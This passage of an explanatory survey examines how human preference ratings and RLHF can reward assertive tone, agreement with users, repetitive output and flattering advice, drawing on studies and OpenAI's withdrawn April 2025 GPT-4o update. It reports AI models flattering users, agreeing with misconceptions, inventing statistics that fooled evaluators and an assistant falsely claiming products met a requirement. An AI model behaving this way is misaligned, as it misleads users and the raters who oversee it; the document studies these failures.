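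To test the effect of tone, the researchers gave models a hidden instruction to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowd workers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The figures below exclude refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
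| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, although the researchers found the most errors there. The workers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in authoritative ones.

The researchers' figures seem to be based on only 50 to 60 answers per row, so the increase from 20.3% to 24.6% could be due to chance. They also acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased judges. Even so, the gap between their figures and the crowd workers' is large in the last two rows.

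More assertive answers also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may sound more confident, so this doesn't show that the tone caused the scores. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways. InstructGPT's hedging about the cannonball suggests that the effect depends on what raters are told to reward.

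Wen and colleagues later saw an authoritative answer persuade an evaluator even though it was wrong. The trained model supported its answer about open-access journals with invented statistics, and the evaluator gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing. After the model was trained, evaluators also approved more of its wrong answers to reading questions with 100% confidence.

Asking raters about accuracy separately doesn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowd workers an answer that belonged to a different request. The workers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgment of the facts.

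### Agreement with the user

Raters may also reward a model for agreeing with a mistaken user, a kind of approval-seeking called sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public collection of helpfulness votes. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, and the researchers estimated how each feature affected raters' choices when the others stayed the same.

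Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

In a more direct test, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. Each prompt had two answers, one that agreed with the user and one that corrected the mistake and explained it. To make the agreeing answer as persuasive as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

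Five crowd workers judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. These workers were not the users who held the false belief, and users defending their own opinions might be harder to persuade.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 showed a similar weakness. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored an answer that agreed with the misconception higher than a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A true answer may therefore score lower simply because it lacks an explanation.

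The test doesn't show how often an ordinary tuned model would produce such persuasive falsehoods. Wen and colleagues point out that Sharma's team explicitly instructed a model to deceive people.

Later evidence suggests that raters' general preference for agreement is weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly answers agreed with users' claims in three collections of human votes. The model's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test examples.

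| Source of votes | Chosen answer agreed more | Equal | Chosen answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena users | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, with raters from five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When one answer was more agreeable than the other, raters chose it about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. These figures aren't adjusted for other differences between the answers, such as length.

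Much of the preference for answers that agree with the user was reasonable, because users are often right. When users made valid factual claims, voters in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena chose the answer that agreed more about 14 percentage points more often than the one that agreed less.

When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, raters on Chatbot Arena favored answers that agreed with the user by 23.4 points, while raters in Community Alignment favored the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the way each project asked for judgments may explain the difference, but the projects also had different raters and prompts. A high preference rate on personal dilemmas is therefore weaker evidence of good advice when it comes from an arena than when raters are told to consider whether the user is wrong.

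A test of single answers can also miss sycophancy that appears later in a conversation. When Sharma and colleagues told assistants that an answer didn't seem right and asked whether they were sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking only "Are you sure?" changed answers in 4–11% of cases. The two tests used different wording and measured different things, so their results don't show a trend.

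OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

### Exam scores before and after tuning

Multiple-choice exams measure knowledge without relying on raters' impressions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's base model with the RLHF-tuned version on a set of these exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam abilities came mainly from pretraining and that RLHF had no significant effect on them.

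Multiple-choice questions work well for comparing base and tuned models because a base model only has to continue the text with a letter. Free-response questions make a fair comparison harder, since a tuned model is better at following instructions about how to answer.

OpenAI did not publish how often people preferred the tuned GPT-4 to its base model. In MT-Bench results from Zhao and colleagues, the tuned model outscored the prompted base model, especially on follow-up questions. Together with the exam results, these scores suggest that tuning made GPT-4 much better at conversation but barely changed its exam knowledge.

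A preference rate doesn't show whether a model gained knowledge or improved in some other way. Raters preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 on 70.2% of 5,214 user prompts, and they preferred InstructGPT to a well-prompted GPT-3 about as often, 71% of the time. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects (86.4% against 70.0%), and on a set of programming problems (67.0% against 48.1%). But InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks.

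GPT-4's exam scores stayed flat after RLHF, but tuning can affect other models differently. *FLASK* (2023) reports that RLHF improved the logical thinking of Vicuna-13B, an open model, but lowered its performance on every other skill tested. The researchers suspect that the RLHF data was worse than the data used for the earlier fine-tuning.

Newer comparisons are also harder to interpret. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) compares Meta's base and tuned models but warns that the difference between them combines the effects of RLHF, instruction tuning, safety filtering and format changes.

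### When raters notice errors

The answers people prefer are often also more accurate. InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the prompt contained the necessary information. In OpenAI's 2019 study, the summaries that raters liked were copied from the source text and were mostly accurate. In both cases, raters could compare the answer with a text in front of them.

Wen's evaluators had the text but not enough time to read all of it. A QuALITY passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,750 words, which takes 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The evaluators could read about a fifth of it in their three minutes. The people who had established the correct answers had no time limit.

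Access to outside sources has the same limitation. Hosking and colleagues told crowd workers to use Wikipedia or Google to check facts, but paid them £0.60 for each pair of answers. The median pay came to more than £13 an hour, which implies that workers typically spent less than three minutes checking both answers for several kinds of error. Sharma and colleagues barred their raters from using the internet because they wanted to know how well people judge subjects outside their expertise.

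Paying evaluators for accuracy may help, but it did not prevent the errors in Wen's study. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. They had also passed a training round that screened out people who simply agreed with the model.

Evaluators with programming experience also missed some mistakes, although they caught more when the code was easy to follow. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so their results don't show how much more time or expertise evaluators would have needed to judge correctness reliably.

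A tester can measure how well raters catch errors by including questions with known answers and recording t and f, the approval rates for correct and wrong answers. Rearranging the approval formula then gives an estimate of how many answers are correct on similar questions without known answers:

c = (approval − f) / (t − f)

These rates have to come from the model under test. In the earlier example, approval after training was 67.6%, t was 70% and f was 65.1%, which gives the true value, 50% correct. With the earlier model's f of 41.0%, the same formula would give about 92%. Even with the right f, t and f are so close that an error of one percentage point in the approval rate changes the estimate by about 20 points.

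## Checking preferences against originality, variety and later benefit

Poems and personal advice can't be checked against a correct answer, so a tester who doubts the votes needs another standard. Readers may want a poem to be original, or a tenth poem to differ from the first nine, and people who ask for advice presumably want it to turn out well. A vote between two answers may not reflect any of these wants.

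### Original poems and pleasant ones

Readers can recognize originality without preferring it. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had Llama 3.1 70B and two tuned versions of it write four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, online participants compared random pairs drawn from five poems per model. In separate tasks, they chose the more original poem, the more pleasant one or the one they preferred.

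Each combination of four topics and three questions was a separate contest, making 12 contests. Each had 15 poems and 60 comparisons, for a total of 720 comparisons. A variant of the Bradley–Terry model turned the votes into rankings. The table shows how many contests each model's poems won.

| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Most preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct (tuned by Meta) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
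| Tulu 3 (tuned by other researchers) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The preference ranking had an average correlation of 0.34 with the pleasantness ranking and −0.08 with the originality ranking. One of the base model's coffee poems is about caffeine and brain receptors, while one of Tulu's calls coffee "a soothing friend".

This is a very small study. If the three models were equally original, the base model would win all four originality contests about 1.2% of the time (1/3 to the fourth power), so luck is an unlikely explanation for that result. Luck is a more plausible explanation for a model winning none of the four pleasantness contests, since that would happen to any given model about 20% of the time if all three were equally pleasant. Each poem also appeared in an average of only eight comparisons per contest, which makes the rankings noisy and pulls correlations towards zero.

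The contest format favors an uneven model, because only the best poem counts. West and Potts chose it because people usually judge art by its best examples. A user who takes the first poem gets a typical one, and the base model's typical poem did badly, with a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. An original poem also isn't necessarily a good one, and nobody asked poets or critics to judge the quality of these poems.

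If raters don't reward originality, RLHF is unlikely to teach it. Even when expert readers prefer the more creative text, the reward model may not score it higher. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study from the technology company ByteDance and its partners, tested this with 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The researchers removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors and avoided large differences in length within pairs. Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3, mainly for creativity, style and emotional effect. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least a point.

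Four standard reward models picked the better text 52.7% of the time, barely above chance. The researchers say reward models reach 95% on a benchmark where the worse answer contains an error or breaks a rule. They conclude that RLHF mainly teaches models to avoid objective faults.

Reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring did better, but less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives 81.8% for this type, which is the English result of the best of three models. The other two scored 56.8% and 62.5%. Two different reward models in the results also have identical English scores in seven of eight genres. This looks like a copying error, though leaving one of them out would barely change the average.

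The study also controlled loosely for length, since the lengths of the preferred English texts varied three times as much as those of the rejected ones. The annotators were specialists with eight hours of training, so the preferences of a reward model trained on ordinary raters' choices may differ from theirs partly because ordinary raters like different writing. The study compares reward models, so it doesn't show whether a tuned model writes less creatively than its base.

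### Why one answer per model hides repetition

A model that gives everyone nearly the same story can have an excellent preference rate. For a single prompt x, the rate is

Σ P(y | x) × w(y)

where the sum runs over every answer y the model might give, P(y | x) is the probability of that answer, and w(y) is how often raters would prefer it to the comparison model's answer. This is a weighted average. Suppose a model has three stories about a frog, which raters would prefer 60%, 70% and 80% of the time. If it tells each equally often, its preference rate is 70%. If it always tells the third, the rate rises to 80%.

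A preference test rewards repetition, because a model gets the highest preference rate by always giving its most popular answer to a prompt. RLHF creates the same incentive. Without the penalty for drifting from the SFT model, a model would get the highest average reward by giving the highest-scoring answer every time.

West and Potts asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each. Most of Llama-Instruct's answers were 7. The base model's answers also leaned towards 7, but much less. A rater judging a single answer would have no reason to object to a 7, so the lack of variety shows only when the question is asked many times.

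When the researchers asked for ten numbers at once, the tuned models most often gave ten different ones, which would happen in about 0.15% of random lists. Predictability also hurt the tuned models in rock-paper-scissors against a program with access to the probability of each move. The 70B base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Llama-Instruct won 17% and lost 67%.

This may not matter to a single user asking a single question, but it does matter to someone who asks for ten product names and to a teacher whose thirty students ask the same assistant for a story idea.

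### How much variety tuning removes

Measuring variety requires many answers to the same prompt. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) had SFT and RLHF versions of LLaMA 7B write 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. They measured variety in wording, meaning and logic. On the logic measure, two summaries count as more different if they contradict each other and less different if one implies the other.

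The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, which suggests that it tended towards one style whatever the subject. The two models did not differ meaningfully on the logical measure. GPT-4, which stood in for human raters, still preferred the RLHF model's summaries.

Both performance and variety fell when the researchers strengthened the drift penalty, even though the penalty keeps the model closer to the more varied SFT model. In early experiments, they found no loss of variety in longer answers to general instructions, but they suspect that their measures work poorly on long texts.

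Later work shows that RLHF is not the only cause of the loss of variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three tuned versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, through each step of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The figures are percentages of the base model's variety.

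| Version | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

DPO stands for direct preference optimization. The reinforcement learning used automatic rewards rather than a model of human votes. Think lost most of its variety during SFT, when it imitated only two other models. Instruct learned from a wider range of sources and lost less at that step, but lost more when it learned from preferences. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data matters at least as much as the method. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model, which had already lost variety, and recovered some of it.

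In their story-writing comparisons, a language model used as judge preferred stories by Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time. But the stories it preferred were less varied. By a measure of how many effectively different texts a set contains, 16 base-model stories were equivalent to 6.9 different stories, and 16 from Think or Instruct to about 2.6. RL-Zero kept almost all the base model's variety but won only about half its comparisons.

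Part of the lost variety was worthless because it came from differences among wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of short programming problems and 83% remained on instructions with checkable requirements, such as a required format.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, dispute that tuning reduces useful variety, arguing that only answers of adequate quality should count. For 108 open-ended programming tasks, they had each model write 32 programs, discarded those that failed to run properly, and treated two programs as the same if they gave the same outputs. By this standard, models tuned on preferences or with reinforcement learning offered more variety than base models or SFT models. Among working programs alone, these models repeated themselves more than SFT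 models did, but they wrote so many more working programs that they produced more distinct ones overall.

Suppose a base model and a tuned model each write 32 programs. The base model writes 8 that work, all distinct, and the tuned model writes 28 that work, of which 12 are distinct. The tuned model repeats itself far more, but the user still gets four more distinct working programs to choose from.

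The scoring formula makes the programming result less certain. As printed, it counts a working program and a broken one as two different programs. If half of a model's 32 programs worked and those were all identical, the model would score 52% for variety despite producing only one distinct working program. The researchers also tested 100 story prompts with a formula that avoids this problem, and the tuned models again did better. But a language model graded the quality of each story, and the formula multiplies the difference between two stories by their quality, so better stories raise the variety score even if they are no more different.

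Both groups can be right, since a tuned model may give more usable answers than its base model but repeat some of them. A tester can check this by having each model answer the same prompt ten times, asking raters to discard the unacceptable answers, and counting how many different ones remain. Raters could also vote on variety if they compared two sets of answers instead of two single answers.

### Flattering advice

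Some raters choose agreement over truth on questions that have a known answer. In a personal conflict, agreement may instead do harm by influencing what the person does next. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this with 2,405 people in the United States.

In two of the experiments, people imagined being in a dilemma taken from a Reddit forum, where users had voted that the poster was in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Everyone then rated the reply or chatbot, how much they felt they were in the right, and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the effect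 of the flattering version in points on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, varied tone | Imagined conflict, varied source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People also trusted the flattering version more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received the critical version apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering one. How right people felt and how willing they were to make amends did not differ significantly by whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral, or whether it was said to come from a person or an AI.

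Commercial models often flatter in this way. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 of them Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and the models endorsed the poster's behaviour 51% of the time on average. In one case described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. In the most popular human reply, a user explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

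These experiments had no neutral version, because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so the results can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. The experiments also measured intentions right after one conversation, not whether anyone later made peace. In the live chats, the researchers heard only one side of each conflict, and some participants may have been right to feel less need to apologize.

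Each participant rated only one version, so the quality ratings don't show how often people would prefer one version to the other. The higher-rated version would probably still win a direct comparison, and a company that chose between the two by user ratings would pick the one that made people less willing to apologize.

### Ratings after the outcome

One remedy is to ask people for a second rating once they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with a shopping assistant in *RLHS*. They argue that a rating given right after a conversation depends on the outcome the user expects, which the assistant can inflate by exaggerating. Once the user has seen the actual outcome, exaggeration no longer helps the assistant's rating.

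The researchers trained two versions of Llama 3 8B. A larger language model played the customer and chose between pairs of conversations. For one version, the larger model chose immediately. For the other, it chose after seeing a simulated result of the purchase. Then 200 people each used one of the two assistants. Each person received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asked the assistant about three products whose features they couldn't see, and decided whether to buy one. They rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and could keep or return it. Everyone then rated the assistant again.

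| Result | Trained on immediate choices | Trained on choices after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |

In the last row, a purchase that failed the requirement scores −1 and no purchase scores 0. A suitable purchase scores up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

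The two assistants looked equally good before the outcome was known, so an ordinary rating test would have found no difference between them. In the researchers' simplified example, an assistant trained on immediate choices claims that two products have 8K resolution when neither does, while an assistant trained on later choices says that none of the products has it.

Hindsight was unusually easy in this study because participants found out within minutes whether the requirement had been met. Someone who takes career advice may wait years for a result and never learn what the other choice would have brought. The "human feedback" in training also came from a language model, so the study doesn't show how often real customers' votes would produce a dishonest assistant.

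*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected later ratings in everyday life. Its browser extension asked people to rate a conversation with a chatbot, then asked again when it detected a related event, such as an emailed booking confirmation after a conversation about holiday destinations. Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations a second time. Their trust in the answers changed, mostly downwards, and they often said they had since checked other sources or looked at their options again.

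The study had eight participants, so it mainly shows that the method works. The change in trust was barely significant (p = 0.045), and trust was one of six qualities participants rated. If nothing had changed, six independent tests would still produce at least one result that strong about a quarter of the time.

An easier option is to ask raters to predict the later benefit. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), participants ranked six replies by which the person asking would most want at that moment, and also by which would help most in the longer run. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters ranked four replies for overall quality, then imagined that the person followed each one for several months and ranked them again. Comparing the two rankings can show where raters see a conflict between comfort and help, but the second ranking is still a forecast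 by people who won't see the result.

Long studies can also be hard to interpret. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week experiment in which people were assigned different types of chatbot and conversation. These assignments had no significant effect on the outcomes measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already unhappy.

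### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can misjudge how to weigh favourable votes against other evidence, as OpenAI did with a flattering GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. The company described the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after releasing the update.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

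Before the release, the update did well on most of OpenAI's automatic tests. The company also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users received the new model while others kept the old one. Comparisons of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use suggested that users liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery. The company had to choose between the test results and the testers' impressions, and it released the update because users had responded well.

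The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. The model was endorsing people's doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

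In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In its later account, it wrote that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now stop a release even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI also said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try certain models early.

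OpenAI published no figures from the A/B tests, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update. User feedback helped reveal the problem within days, so OpenAI's account doesn't show that users as a whole wanted flattery. The people in the small tests may have noticed less than millions of users did, or the thumbs ratings and usage figures may not have been able to capture what bothered them.

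### When pleasant and dependable answers are enough

For many products, a preference vote may still be the right measure. Most people who ask an assistant for a summary or a polite email want it to be clear, pleasant and reliable. They read only one answer, so they lose nothing if the model gives someone else the same one. A company running a help desk would even want uniform answers, since two customers with the same problem should get the same instructions.

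Lower variety often comes with greater reliability. Karouzos and colleagues report that the Olmo 3 base model solved 56% of a set of school mathematics problems in one attempt, while the Think version solved 93%. With 16 attempts, every model they tested solved 94–97%. The base model could therefore find most of the answers given enough attempts, but a person who asks only once would much prefer the tuned model. In the earlier study, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that an RLHF model kept more of its performance than an SFT model on multi-step instructions unlike those in its training. They recommend RLHF for chatbots that must handle unfamiliar requests, and suggest that SFT may suit story generation better.

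This defence works best when users can judge an answer as they read it and are the only people it affects. It is weaker for brainstorming, where users can tell little from one answer about how varied the next nine will be, and for purchases like those in Liang's experiment, where users gave good ratings to an assistant that had misled them. It is weakest when an answer harms someone else, because that person doesn't get to rate it. In Cheng's live chats, only the users could rate the chatbot that took their side in a quarrel.
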